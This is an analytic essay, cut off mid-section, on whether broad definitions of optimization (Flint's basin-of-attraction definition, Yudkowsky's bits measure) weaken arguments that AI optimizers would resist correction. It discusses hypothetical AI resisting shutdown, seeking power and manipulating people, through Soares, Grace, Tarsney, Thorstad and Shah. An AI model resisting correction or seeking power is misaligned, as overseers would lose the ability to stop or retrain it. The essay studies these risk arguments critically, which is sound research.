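# Does a broad definition of optimization undermine arguments that AI optimizers are dangerous?

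## What the convergence definition says, and why balls and gases fall under it

Many arguments that advanced AI could do great harm describe it as an optimizer, a system that steers the world toward particular outcomes even when something gets in its way. But some definitions of optimization also cover a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and perhaps a gas spreading through a box. It is not obvious that such a broad category can still support a warning about AI.

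Optimization has a settled meaning in computer science. An optimization problem consists of an objective function, which scores each candidate, and a feasible region, which is the set of allowed candidates. An optimization algorithm is a program that returns the best candidate or one close to it. Engineers use the word more loosely, for anything that helps a nail factory make more nails for the same money. A program that outputs a number and a crew that rebuilds a factory clearly have something in common, but we can't tell what it is from either usage.

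### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization in terms of whole physical systems. A system's configuration space is the set of all arrangements its parts could be in. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to move into a small target set of configurations from any starting point in a larger surrounding set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way, called perturbations. The more kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and the larger they can be, the more robust it is.

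Let *f*ₜ(*x*) be the configuration the system reaches a time *t* after it was in configuration *x*. The system optimizes if *f*ₜ(*x*) approaches the target set *T* for every *x* in the basin *B*, where *T* lies inside *B* and is much smaller. If a perturbation moves the system to another configuration *x*′, the system still approaches *T* as long as *x*′ is in *B*. Flint's requirement that *T* be smaller than *B* excludes a bottle cap, which only holds water where it already was.

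In dynamical systems theory, the study of systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, *T* is called an attractor, as Flint notes. One reviewer of the essay concluded that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin is by definition still on its way to the target. That seems mathematically right, but the clause is still useful because it requires anyone who applies the definition to say which disturbances the configuration space includes. For example, if only the ball can move, the space has no configuration in which someone has built a wall halfway down the valley.

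Flint's opening example is a few lines of Python that find the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step downhill on some function. The program starts with an estimate of *x* = 1 and moves it downhill on (*x*² − 2)², which reaches its lowest value, zero, where *x*² = 2. Each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. If someone pauses the program with a debugger and changes the estimate to 3, the slope becomes 84 and the next estimate is 2.916. The program still returns to the same answer, to within about a billionth, because it stops once the slope is small enough. Few programs recover from such a change. Overwriting a central variable of a web server halfway through a request will probably make the server crash or return garbage.

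Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, which is too broad. If the program starts at exactly 0, the slope is zero, so it stops and returns 0. A small negative starting estimate leads to minus the square root of two. Above roughly 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimates diverge. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, because every basin has an edge. Flint emphasizes that a system "dies" when it leaves its basin, and describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth, taken as one optimizing system, leaving its own.

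The ball in a valley has the same structure. The configuration space is the ball and the valley, the basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set is the lowest point, or the several low points if the floor is uneven. If someone moves or kicks the ball, it still ends up at the bottom. It tolerates few other disturbances. If someone swaps the ball for a cube, the cube will sit on the slope. But the definition requires a system to withstand only some disturbances, so Flint classes the ball as an optimizing system. The research group Dovetail likewise observes in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that most attempts at a definition would count any system with an attractor, even a dull one.

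The definition may also exclude things that should count as optimization. One reader described a program that differentiates a function symbolically and then solves for the point where the slope is zero. It solves the same kind of problem as gradient descent, but it has no running estimate that could be disturbed and then corrected. Another reader didn't think this was a serious obstacle, because the computer still passes through a sequence of physical states that ends at the answer. That is true, but almost any program that finishes its job goes from a starting state to a small set of final ones, so this description no longer sets the square-root program apart. Robustness would still distinguish it from the symbolic solver, which has very little.

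### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint gives two physical cases that the definition excludes, even though it admits balls in valleys. When the balls on a billiard table are in motion, nudging one a few inches makes them all come to rest in quite different places, so the table does not tend toward any fixed arrangement. A satellite in orbit is not chaotic in that way, but it does not correct itself after a small push and instead stays in a slightly different orbit.

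Both verdicts depend on how the system is described. A reply to the essay, which one commenter passed on from a colleague, pointed out that a satellite in low orbit tends to end up as wreckage on the ground. Thin air and the pressure of sunlight slow it down, and it still falls eventually after almost any modest push. If the target set is wreckage on the ground, the satellite is an optimizing system like the ball in the valley. If one adds thrusters and makes the assigned orbit the target set, it is a different kind of optimizing system, and the drag that caused the convergence before is now a perturbation. The colleague treated the billiard table similarly. Without friction, the balls would keep bouncing, and nearly every ball would eventually drop into a pocket and stay there. "All balls in pockets" is therefore a target set, and friction is a disturbance that stops the table from reaching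 it.

An even simpler redescription of billiards keeps the friction and takes the target set to be every configuration in which no ball is moving. The table ends up in this set however one nudges the balls, and the set is a tiny part of all the combinations of position and speed. So Flint's verdict holds when the target is a particular arrangement of the balls but not when the target is that they are still, and nothing in the definition favors either choice.

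*The ground of optimization* is inconsistent about the satellite. A later passage, on dynamical systems theory, gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into, and so as a system with a target set. The earlier verdict is better, because a limit cycle in the usual sense attracts nearby trajectories. An ideal orbit does not, since every neighboring orbit is just as stable.

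### Improbability instead of robustness

Flint's proposal had an older rival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to found the field of AI alignment, measures optimization by how hard the result would be to hit by chance. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) gives the recipe. Rank all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of the process in question, whether explicit or implicit. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The result is the chance that a blind draw would do equally well. The base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimization power in bits:

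bits of optimization = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

For a one-in-a-million result, this comes to log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits, the figure given in the reference entry *Optimization* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Each further bit halves the size of the target. If the outcomes are not equally likely, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them.

This measure differs from robustness, as a parked car shows. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a working car, so by this measure the Corolla carries an enormous amount of optimization. The bits reflect work that designers and factories did earlier, and Yudkowsky accordingly calls the car optimized without suggesting that it optimizes anything. Flint's definition depends on whether a system, while running, recovers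 from disturbances. The Corolla is not an optimizing system in this sense, because a dented door stays dented. Similarly, someone who wins a lottery with a single ticket has reached a very improbable and welcome outcome but has no tendency to reach it again.

The ball's score on Yudkowsky's measure depends on the baseline used to calculate chance. Suppose the valley is a kilometer across and the ball comes to rest within a patch one meter wide. If the baseline is a ball dropped at a random spot and frozen there, the chance of finding it in the patch is one in a thousand, so the ball scores about 10 bits. If the baseline is what happens when nobody intervenes, gravity brings the ball to the patch every time, so it scores zero. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's longer treatment of the same idea, uses probabilities "in the absence of optimization", which does not settle whether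 the baseline includes gravity. A later review of such measures, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), uses a default distribution, which can be read as one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Nobody acts in the valley, so on that reading the ball scores zero. Yudkowsky's measure, unlike Flint's definition, can therefore exclude the ball, but only after someone specifies what happens by default.

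Yudkowsky also ranks outcomes on a scale, whereas Flint's target set has only an inside and an outside, and this difference affects how broad each idea is. A reader of Flint's essay raised the case of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. At any speed the traveler would like to go faster, so no set of states can serve as the target. Flint conceded the point but hesitated to replace the target set with a ranking, arguing that some ranking will fit whatever any system does, so everything would count as optimizing. The reader doubted that this follows and gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing happens in response if the rock is moved. Flint agreed that the rock should score zero, and came to think that a ranking might work if it were combined with some measure of how tightly it constrains the system.

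### Gases

Whether a gas optimizes depends on what one measures. Suppose a box holds 100 molecules, which drift between its left and right halves until each is equally likely to be in either. If all 100 start on the left, the split soon becomes roughly even. If a piston sweeps them back to the left and is then withdrawn, the split evens out again. Suppose the target set is every split with 40 to 60 molecules on the left. The gas tends toward that set from any starting split and returns after being pushed out, although with so few molecules, random motion also puts it outside the set about 3.5 percent of the time.

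The relative size of this target set depends on how we count the possibilities. One way is to count microstates, each of which specifies which half every molecule is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, a little over 10³⁰. Only one has all the molecules on the left, while about 10²⁹ have exactly fifty on each side. The target set, which covers splits from 40 to 60, contains about 96.5 percent of all microstates, so the gas has narrowed the possibilities by log₂(1 ÷ 0.965), or only about 0.05 bits. Another way is to ignore which molecule is which and count only how many are on the left. That number can be anything from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possibilities, of which 21 are in the target set, and the narrowing is log₂(101 ÷ 21), or about 2.3 bits. The second method gives more than forty times as much narrowing for the same gas and the same target.

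With a realistic amount of gas, the two answers differ greatly. Suppose the box holds 10²² molecules, somewhat less than half a liter of air, and the target set is every split within 5 × 10¹¹ molecules of even. Practically every microstate lies inside this set, so the narrowing measured in microstates is effectively zero. But only one in ten billion of the possible counts lies inside it, so the narrowing measured in counts is 33 bits, far more than for the one-in-a-million shot.

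Flint applies the definition to the whole universe, which is heading toward a featureless equilibrium according to the second law of thermodynamics. Counting microstates, Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or at most an extremely weak one. The overwhelming majority of ways to arrange the universe's matter are already at or near equilibrium, and configurations with stars and galaxies are extremely rare, so the target set fills almost the whole basin. A commenter reached the opposite conclusion by counting conditions as people ordinarily describe them, in terms of temperatures and densities. Counted this way, a thin bath of particles at one uniform temperature is a single condition or close to it, and the universe heads there from every other condition. That would make the universe an extremely powerful optimizer, though an extraordinarily slow one. The same commenter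 gave the example of a metal bar, hot at one end and cold at the other, which evens out its temperature from almost any starting pattern and does so again after someone touches it with a flame.

Flint has a good reason to exclude the gas, since a definition that counts the heat death of the universe as a great feat of optimization seems wrong, but he excludes it by counting microstates, which he does not do for the ball. A ball comes to rest in a valley only because friction turns its energy into heat, which jiggles the atoms of the ground and the air in a vast number of possible ways. If the whole arrangement is sealed off, the number of microstates it could be in does not fall when the ball settles. The laws of mechanics never merge two different microstates into one, so a set of starting microstates can never evolve into a smaller set. Another commenter raised this objection to the essay's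 physical examples in general, arguing that, strictly speaking, no closed physical system moves from a larger set of configurations into a smaller one. For example, dirt, air and fungal spores in a sealed jar will turn into mushrooms, and there are more ways to arrange the atoms afterward than there were before. If we count microstates, the definition therefore excludes the ball as well as the gas, and also the team of builders whom Flint imagines putting up a house inside a sealed chamber.

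Flint recognizes part of the problem, which is that any sealed system eventually runs down to a uniform state, and suggests either an outside source of power or a time limit on the analysis. A respondent added that the system also needs somewhere to release entropy, a logarithmic measure of how many microstates fit its visible condition. A system that narrows its own configurations by some number of bits must export at least that many bits of entropy. *Measuring Optimization Power* had already accounted for entropy this way. If a switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set, forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, so one bit of entropy must go elsewhere, for instance as a harmless photon of waste heat.

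This repair sorts the cases a little. The ball qualifies again, as does a hot metal bar cooling on a bench, because each sheds heat as it settles. The sealed gas arguably still doesn't qualify, since it evens out without exporting anything. This is probably the most principled way to exclude gases, but it doesn't separate the ball from the builders or from a robot. All of them narrow the set of possible states if heat can escape or if we count only the large-scale arrangement, and none of them do if the system is sealed and we count microstates.

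The choice of what to count is a problem outside physics too. One commenter imagined adding to a system's description dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Each added variable makes the basin larger, while the target set stays the same size. A loop that only sets a number to zero would score 32 bits if the computer stores the number in 32 binary digits and 64 bits if it uses 64, though the second loop is hardly a more powerful optimizer.

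### A concept that needs no separate optimizer

Flint made the definition this broad because the usual picture, which separates an optimizer from the thing it optimizes, fits a robot moving a vase but not a tree. The tree is the essay's longest example. It describes a sealed block of space a hundred meters on each side, with soil at the bottom, air above and one seed in the ground. Most arrangements of those atoms are a uniform mixture, and only a minute fraction contain a living tree, let alone a full-grown one. Yet from the seed, or from a sapling, the system moves toward a full-grown tree. It still does so if someone shifts the soil, strips off leaves or saws off a branch, and even a tree cut through at the base may sprout a new trunk.

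Flint concludes that there is no answer to which part of the block does the optimizing, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Natural selection is not inside the block, because it had finished shaping this tree before the seed fell. DNA is inside, but every cell carries its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA builds nothing without the cell around it and the water and sugar that the rest of the tree supplies. Flint proposes asking whether the system as a whole is an optimizing system, rather than whether some component is an optimizer. Some systems, such as the robot and the vase, do divide cleanly into an engine and an object. Flint treats this division as a property that systems can have to different degrees, like robustness and retargetability, which is how easily a small change gives the system a new target.

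Flint proposed this definition as part of a debate about AI. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had described the paradoxes that arise from modeling an agent as separate from the world it acts on, since a real agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and can reason about and change its own workings. Eric Drexler had argued that most useful AI systems are not goal-pursuing agents at all. Flint wanted to define a class of systems that could reshape the world and that people could identify without first finding an agent inside them. The essay gives three examples. A neural network that recognizes faces is AI but does not optimize under Flint's definition. A tree optimizes but is not an agent with a goal. A robot that carries a ball to a chosen spot optimizes and is also an agent with a goal.

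The drawback is that the definition sets no lower limit on how simple an optimizing system can be. A reader asked whether dropping a large black hole into the middle of a galaxy would turn the galaxy into an optimizing system whose target is an even larger black hole. Flint said yes, and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill. Flint added that a black hole does not respond in any meaningful way to obstacles, and that the definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

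## How a broad definition could weaken an argument for danger

Many warnings about AI contain some version of this argument:

1. Advanced AI systems will be optimizers.
2. Optimizers resist whatever stands between them and their targets, including people who try to correct them.
3. Therefore advanced AI systems will resist correction.

Correcting a system can mean switching it off, retraining it or giving it a different goal. Even if the argument shows that a system would resist correction, it doesn't show that catastrophe would follow, because the system could resist and lose, or could be pursuing something harmless. But an AI system that people can always correct is much less frightening, so it matters a lot whether the argument works.

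The argument works only if "optimizer" means the same thing in both premises. Under Flint's convergence definition, the first premise is easy to accept. A warehouse robot that brings each parcel to the right shelf, even after someone moves the parcel or blocks an aisle, is an optimizing system, and companies have obvious reasons to build such machines. But a ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, and it is a counterexample to the second premise because it comes to rest against a board if someone lays one across the slope.

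Suppose instead that an optimizer is a system that works out what could keep it from its goal and acts to prevent that. Optimizers would then plausibly resist correction, because a person reaching for the off switch could keep them from their goals. But the first premise now needs evidence about how AI systems will choose their actions, not just evidence that they will reliably finish their tasks. Anyone who accepts the first premise in the broad sense and the second in the narrow sense commits the fallacy of equivocation, because "optimizer" means something different in each premise.

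Every optimizing system resists some perturbations, even if only a push uphill, so it is easy to assume that it would also resist a person's attempt to stop or change it, which is the kind of resistance that matters to the risk argument. Flint's own example of a robot that keeps a ball at the bottom of a valley shows that a system can have the first kind of resistance without the second. The robot would lift the ball over a barrier that gravity could not overcome, but it might do nothing to stop a programmer from flipping one sign in its code, which could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

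One reader restated the risk argument in Flint's terms without making this mistake. In this version, as AI programs learn to solve more kinds of tasks, people will use them for more valuable work, and the programs will also withstand more kinds of perturbation, "possibly including" attempts to turn them off. They might then converge strongly on something nobody wanted. The argument still needs evidence that the programs would withstand attempts to turn them off. The reader also had to limit the account to "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and conceded that it would still cover accounting software, which together with a bookkeeper tends toward correct books.

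### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) makes an argument close to the three-step one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it under the username So8res. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. This is nearly Flint's definition, and it also makes no claim about what happens inside the system. Soares would not ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but he might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

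Soares was answering people who were reassured that language models in 2023 didn't seem to want much. Soares regards this as almost the same fact as the models being bad at long projects. A large engineering project keeps running into unforeseen problems, and a system can finish it only by returning to the same target after each one. Soares adds that this target need not be the one its developers intended. Humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. Soares concludes that once developers have built a system that can overcome obstacles in general, it will treat anyone who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

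That last step risks equivocation, because a system can overcome a wide variety of obstacles without overcoming, or even opposing, a shutdown command. Soares's reason for the step is that a system that copes with problems nobody listed in advance has a general skill, which would probably also work against people. This is a reason to think the system *could* resist correction, but the argument requires that it *would*. A later reviewer of the post pointed out that an AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail when the two conflict, as it often does in people.

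Commenters disagreed about whether the definition was too broad. One imagined a language model that gives good advice on how to reach any goal in the face of obstacles. If someone connects it to equipment that carries out the advice, the combination meets Soares's definition, though the model may have no goal of its own. The commenter denied that this was the kind of wanting that arguments for AI risk need. A defender of Soares replied that a system that wants whatever its user asks for does want something, and would be very safe. The defender agreed that the danger depends on people failing to notice or control what an AI wants, but did not think that failure belonged in the definition. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it means that an argument that an AI is dangerous must show more than that it wants things in this sense.

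### Grace's objection to "goal-directed"

The same charge applies to arguments that call AI systems "goal-directed" rather than optimizers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reconstructs the usual case for existential risk before criticizing it. The case is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that goal-directed systems will probably aim for outcomes about as bad as an empty universe, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future. People expect goal-directedness because it is economically useful, because training may produce it by accident, and because a system with inconsistent preferences may have reason to make itself more consistent. Grace doubts that all three are reasons to expect the kind of goal-directedness that would make most goals deadly.

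In Grace's account, the kind of optimization that would be dangerous is utility maximization, which means always taking the action that scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes, given one's beliefs. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, at least if its goal is hard to satisfy completely and extends beyond the near future. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make everything a red cube, but they would have a reason to fight over energy if either project might run out of it.

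A system can also tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and describes a spectrum of them that runs from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a far more extreme system that would fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace also describes a house-tidying machine made of a vast number of fixed reflexes, such as one that moves it north whenever it is in the hallway. It could be very reliable in that house, but it would not look for new ways to keep the house tidy or try to make itself more consistent. The machine is goal-directed enough to be worth buying and has no reason to resist its owner.

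Grace thinks buyers may even prefer such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But this is weak evidence about what companies will build when they are competing to automate more of the work.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept a broad definition, on which a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. People will obviously build such systems, and Jenner and Treutlein agree that one that only drives a car from one place to another can be safe. They think the danger comes from hard objectives. If all of humanity cannot currently achieve something, a system that reliably achieves it must find ways that people have not found, and Jenner and Treutlein expect most of these to include steps like acquiring resources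 or manipulating people.

This reply avoids the equivocation because it no longer infers danger from goal-directedness alone. Its weak point is the claim about routes. A new proof of a hard theorem, for example, is a route nobody had found, and it need not involve taking anything from anyone. The claim is more convincing for objectives that other people or AI systems are working against. Jenner and Treutlein note that winning an election, Grace's example, becomes harder once the opposing party also has a capable AI.

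### The narrow reading in recent work

Several more recent papers explicitly adopt the narrow reading. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines artificial agents, roughly, as AI systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. For the formal results, Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the usual argument that training will push any capable system toward maximizing expected utility.

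For such agents, the claim that optimizers resist correction has some mathematical support. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves nine other outcomes possible. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so there is only a one in ten chance that it prefers to be switched off. This example simplifies a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off.

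Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that this kind of counting can yield absurd predictions. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. In the toy example, if Dreamland contains 90 final outcomes and the nine others remain, the agent prefers Dreamland about 91 percent of the time. If we trust that result, people can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If we reject it because a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike, the original count also gave us little reason to expect agents to resist being turned off. This is a strong objection to counting arguments, but a particular goal could still require an agent to keep running.

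Tarsney's conclusion is more favorable to the risk argument, though still modest. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, but we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is more informative when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad also separates two claims that people often treat as one: that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. More money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower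 humanity permanently.

Clearing the valley of boards would help the ball reach the bottom, but the ball does not clear them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar distinction about shutdown. If a goal requires a system to run for some time, it follows from the goal itself that switching the system off early makes success less likely. That the agent counts this as a loss is a separate assumption. Without it, shutdown is like a board in the ball's path. It makes success less likely, but that alone does not imply that the agent will try to prevent it. Even agents that do choose by their goals may not resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that if an agent's basic desires are random, we should not give better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival.

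The first premise is also open to dispute on the narrow reading. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson examine an argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They assume agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization and take no position on whether such agents are realistic. This simplifies their analysis, but anyone applying the argument to real AI must still show that real systems come close enough to these agents. Tarsney thinks it debatable whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway because systems that carry out complex plans can replace human labor.

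*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea of a single optimizer with one overriding goal. It argues that living things have many inconsistent values that hold each other in check, so a course of action that is extreme by one standard tends to lose to alternatives. Truly intelligent AI, it argues, would have to be similarly flexible. If so, an AI would be less likely to turn the planet into paperclips, but not clearly less likely to resist shutdown, because each competing goal that requires it to keep running gives it another reason to resist.

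### Harmless members and unlike dangers

Critics complain that broad definitions include harmless things like the ball, or that they group together dangerous things that have little in common. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made the second complaint in a review of Flint's essay. Kosoy considers learning essential to agency, and argued that people who ignore it and speak only of "optimization risks" will have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection. The same would go for runaway global warming and the possibility that a particle accelerator triggers vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space forms and expands without limit.

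These examples fit the convergence definition fairly well. An epidemic keeps growing after doctors isolate a few patients, as long as each case still leads to more than one new case on average. A vacuum bubble keeps growing once it passes a critical size. But these dangers need different remedies from each other and from AI, since vaccines would not stop a vacuum bubble and retraining does not apply to a warming climate. Kosoy argues that people need to know where the boundary of AI risk lies to look for solutions, and the convergence definition does not separate AI risk from these other dangers.

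A definition that required convergence to withstand very large disturbances would exclude the ball but still include the vacuum bubble, so it would fix only one of the two complaints. The complaints also have different consequences. Pandemics are dangerous, so putting advanced AI in the same category does not show that AI is safe. It only makes the category a poor guide to what people should do about AI.

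A broad category can group together dangers whose remedies conflict, though some people regard its breadth as an advantage. The forum post *Optimization & AI Risk* describes intelligence as the power to push the world into improbable states. It argues that too much of this is generally bad, because a world that someone else has strongly optimized is unlikely to be one you would choose. The post treats a misaligned AI that pursues its own goal and a group that uses AI to stage a coup as two cases of the same problem. In both cases, someone or something imposes an outcome on everyone else. But an AI that obeys every instruction removes the danger of a misaligned AI and makes the coup easier.

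A broad definition of optimization weakens only arguments that infer danger merely from something being an optimizing system. The ball is a harmless optimizing system, so being one is not, on its own, a reason to expect danger. The concept may still help us understand dangerous AI, just as chemistry explains why cyanide is poisonous even though most chemicals are harmless in the amounts people encounter. But the broad definition does weaken the three-step argument if "optimizer" there means what Flint means by "optimizing system".

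### Three questions for any replacement

People who want to keep the three-step argument can narrow the definition of "optimizer" or keep it broad and add some further property that makes certain optimizers dangerous. Either way, we can ask the same questions about whatever notion is supposed to carry the argument:

- Does it exclude the ball?
- Does it include the AI systems that people fear?
- Does it supply a reason to expect those systems to resist correction?

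The definition "runs on silicon chips" easily excludes the ball and includes most of the systems people worry about, but it gives no reason to expect resistance, since a pocket calculator also runs on a chip. Answering the third question therefore requires an explanation, which a definition can't supply just by stipulating the answer. In an old forum exchange about whether to call powerful AI an "optimizer", one participant complained that the proposed definition, a process that changes its environment to achieve a predetermined result, assumed its conclusion. The participant suggested saying "scary AI" instead and agreeing that scary AI is scary by definition. The complaint seems unfair to that particular definition, because a thermostat meets it too. But it would be fair against anyone who defined optimizers as systems that resist correction, since they would still have to show that advanced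 AI systems are optimizers, and all of the difficulty would lie there.

Asking the second question helps avoid the opposite mistake. If a definition is so strict that few real systems meet it, people may feel reassured that a given AI "isn't really an optimizer". That reassurance would be unjustified even if the three-step argument were sound, because the argument does not imply that only optimizers resist correction.

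Utility maximization, the notion that Grace considered, does well on two of the questions. It excludes the ball, unless one insists on describing the ball as maximizing how low it lies. It also explains why a system might resist being switched off, since for many goals a maximizer would score worse if that happened. But Grace points out that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pursues goals is at best a pseudo-agent. To include the systems people fear, the notion has to cover approximate maximizers, and Grace sees no established answer to how close the approximation must be to cause disaster.

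## Treating optimization as a matter of degree

One response to the ball in the valley is to accept that it optimizes, but only weakly. On this view, systems become dangerous as they optimize more strongly. Harmless examples would then not count against the risk argument, just as harmless candles don't show that fires are safe. Many people who worry about AI already talk this way. Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, for example, traces the danger of powerful AI to its ability to "strongly optimize" its environment.

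A house fire is more dangerous than a candle because it gives off more heat, and we know why more heat hurts people. To make a similar argument about optimization, we need to know what a strong optimizer has more of than a ball rolling downhill, and why having more of it would make a system resist correction.

### A ball with a robot

Flint answers that the ball with the robot is more robust than the ball alone. The robot, which lifts the ball over barriers, lets the system withstand many more kinds of perturbation without changing the target set or the places where the ball can start. Flint describes a series of systems between these two and concludes that optimization comes in degrees. A ball with a small motor that starts whenever the ball gets stuck would belong somewhere in the middle.

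The series is less orderly than it looks, because adding the robot introduces new weaknesses. One flipped bit in its memory can disable it. Flint points out that a microscopic change will rarely stop a ball from reaching the bottom of a valley but can easily break a modern computer system. We can still call the ball and robot together more robust than the ball alone, as Flint does, but only if we decide that withstanding barriers matters more than withstanding memory errors.

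*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tries to make degree precise in a much simpler world. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once at each step by a fixed rule. The paper calls a pattern robust for a property, within a set of surroundings, if the board eventually acquires that property whichever of those surroundings the pattern starts in. Its counterpart to the ball is the "eater", a small pattern that absorbs others that crawl into it, leaving only the eater on the board. Its counterpart to the ball with a robot is a hypothetical "mobile eater" that moves around the board to find and consume other patterns.

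On this account, a system looks more like an optimizer as the set of surroundings gets larger and the target gets narrower. But the paper doesn't settle how to measure the size of either. It considers counting the states in the target, counting live cells, and using the length of the shortest program that describes the target, and finds no clearly correct choice. Breadth was a problem even in this small world. The empty board was at first counted as an optimizing system, because it recovers if someone adds a few stray cells that soon die out. The example was withdrawn because every finite pattern recovers from stray cells in its empty areas, so by that standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system.

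### Shah's version of the risk argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, restated the risk argument in Flint's terms. His version is probably the best attempt to base the argument on degrees of robustness, and it starts from a few definitions.

A task is an environment together with a target set. A program solves the task if adding the program to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. For instance, a flat that gathers dust becomes an optimizing system for clean floors once it contains a good cleaning robot. The program's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how robust it is along the way. Its generality depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it performs on them. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

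1. As AI programs become more general, people will apply them to more economically valuable tasks.
2. The programs will also withstand more kinds of perturbation.
3. Those perturbations may include people's attempts to switch the programs off.
4. A program may converge on a target that people didn't want, and such targets tend to be bad.

If all of this holds, people may end up with programs that steer strongly toward a bad outcome and are hard to stop. Shah treats expected utility maximization as only one possible design for an AI, and he counts it as an advantage that the argument does not require that design.

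The first premise is easy to accept. The second is only partly true by definition. Shah counts robustness toward generality, but a program could also become more general by solving more tasks without becoming more robust on any of them. Shah gives a better reason for it elsewhere in the same discussion. The real world is complicated and noisy, so for most useful tasks it isn't enough to put things in the right arrangement once, and people will want systems that keep correcting toward the target.

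The fourth premise relies on the fragility of value, the idea that a future can lose most of its worth if it leaves out even one of the things people care about. This premise doesn't depend on robustness. Flint's rough definition of an aligned AI, given in a reply to Shah, shows why. When an aligned AI joins a person who is pursuing a goal, the target set stays the same, but the two together reach it faster or more robustly than the person would alone. By this definition, the best AI and the worst could be equally strong optimizers. More robustness raises the stakes, but whether the outcome is good or bad depends on the target.

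Shah's restriction to "interesting" tasks excludes gases by stipulation, since he gives arranging air molecules in particular configurations as an example of what he doesn't mean. This does little harm, because the first premise concerns work that people will pay for, but the restriction isn't principled. People also pay for ceiling fans, which even out a room's temperature by mixing its air. And knowing that a task is interesting doesn't help us predict whether a program that performs it will resist correction.

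Accounting programs still meet Shah's definition of an optimizing AI, and they are harder to exclude because correct books are an interesting target by anyone's standards. Shah suggested that requiring the system to be robust to perturbations in any human behavior might exclude them. Accounting software would fail this test because the books fall behind if the bookkeeper stops entering receipts.

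This repair has a problem because pressing an off switch is also human behavior. If we take "any" literally, a program counts as an optimizing AI only if people can't stop it by switching it off. The third premise would then be true by definition, but it would no longer be obvious that anyone will build such programs. If we make an exception for off switches, the definition is reasonable again, but the third premise needs its own evidence. Shah wrote only that the perturbations would "possibly" include attempts to turn the AI off, so he may not have thought this followed from the rest.

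### Putting a number on it

The argument would be easier to use if we could put every system on one scale and say where on it danger starts. In an exchange with another reader, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin of attraction. We can express this ratio in bits, as we did for the gas, and test the measure on the ball and the robot.

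Suppose the slope is a track of 1,024 cells with the target cell at the bottom. The ball reaches the bottom from every cell, so it scores log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. Adding the robot leaves the score at 10 bits, because the ball already reaches the target from every cell.

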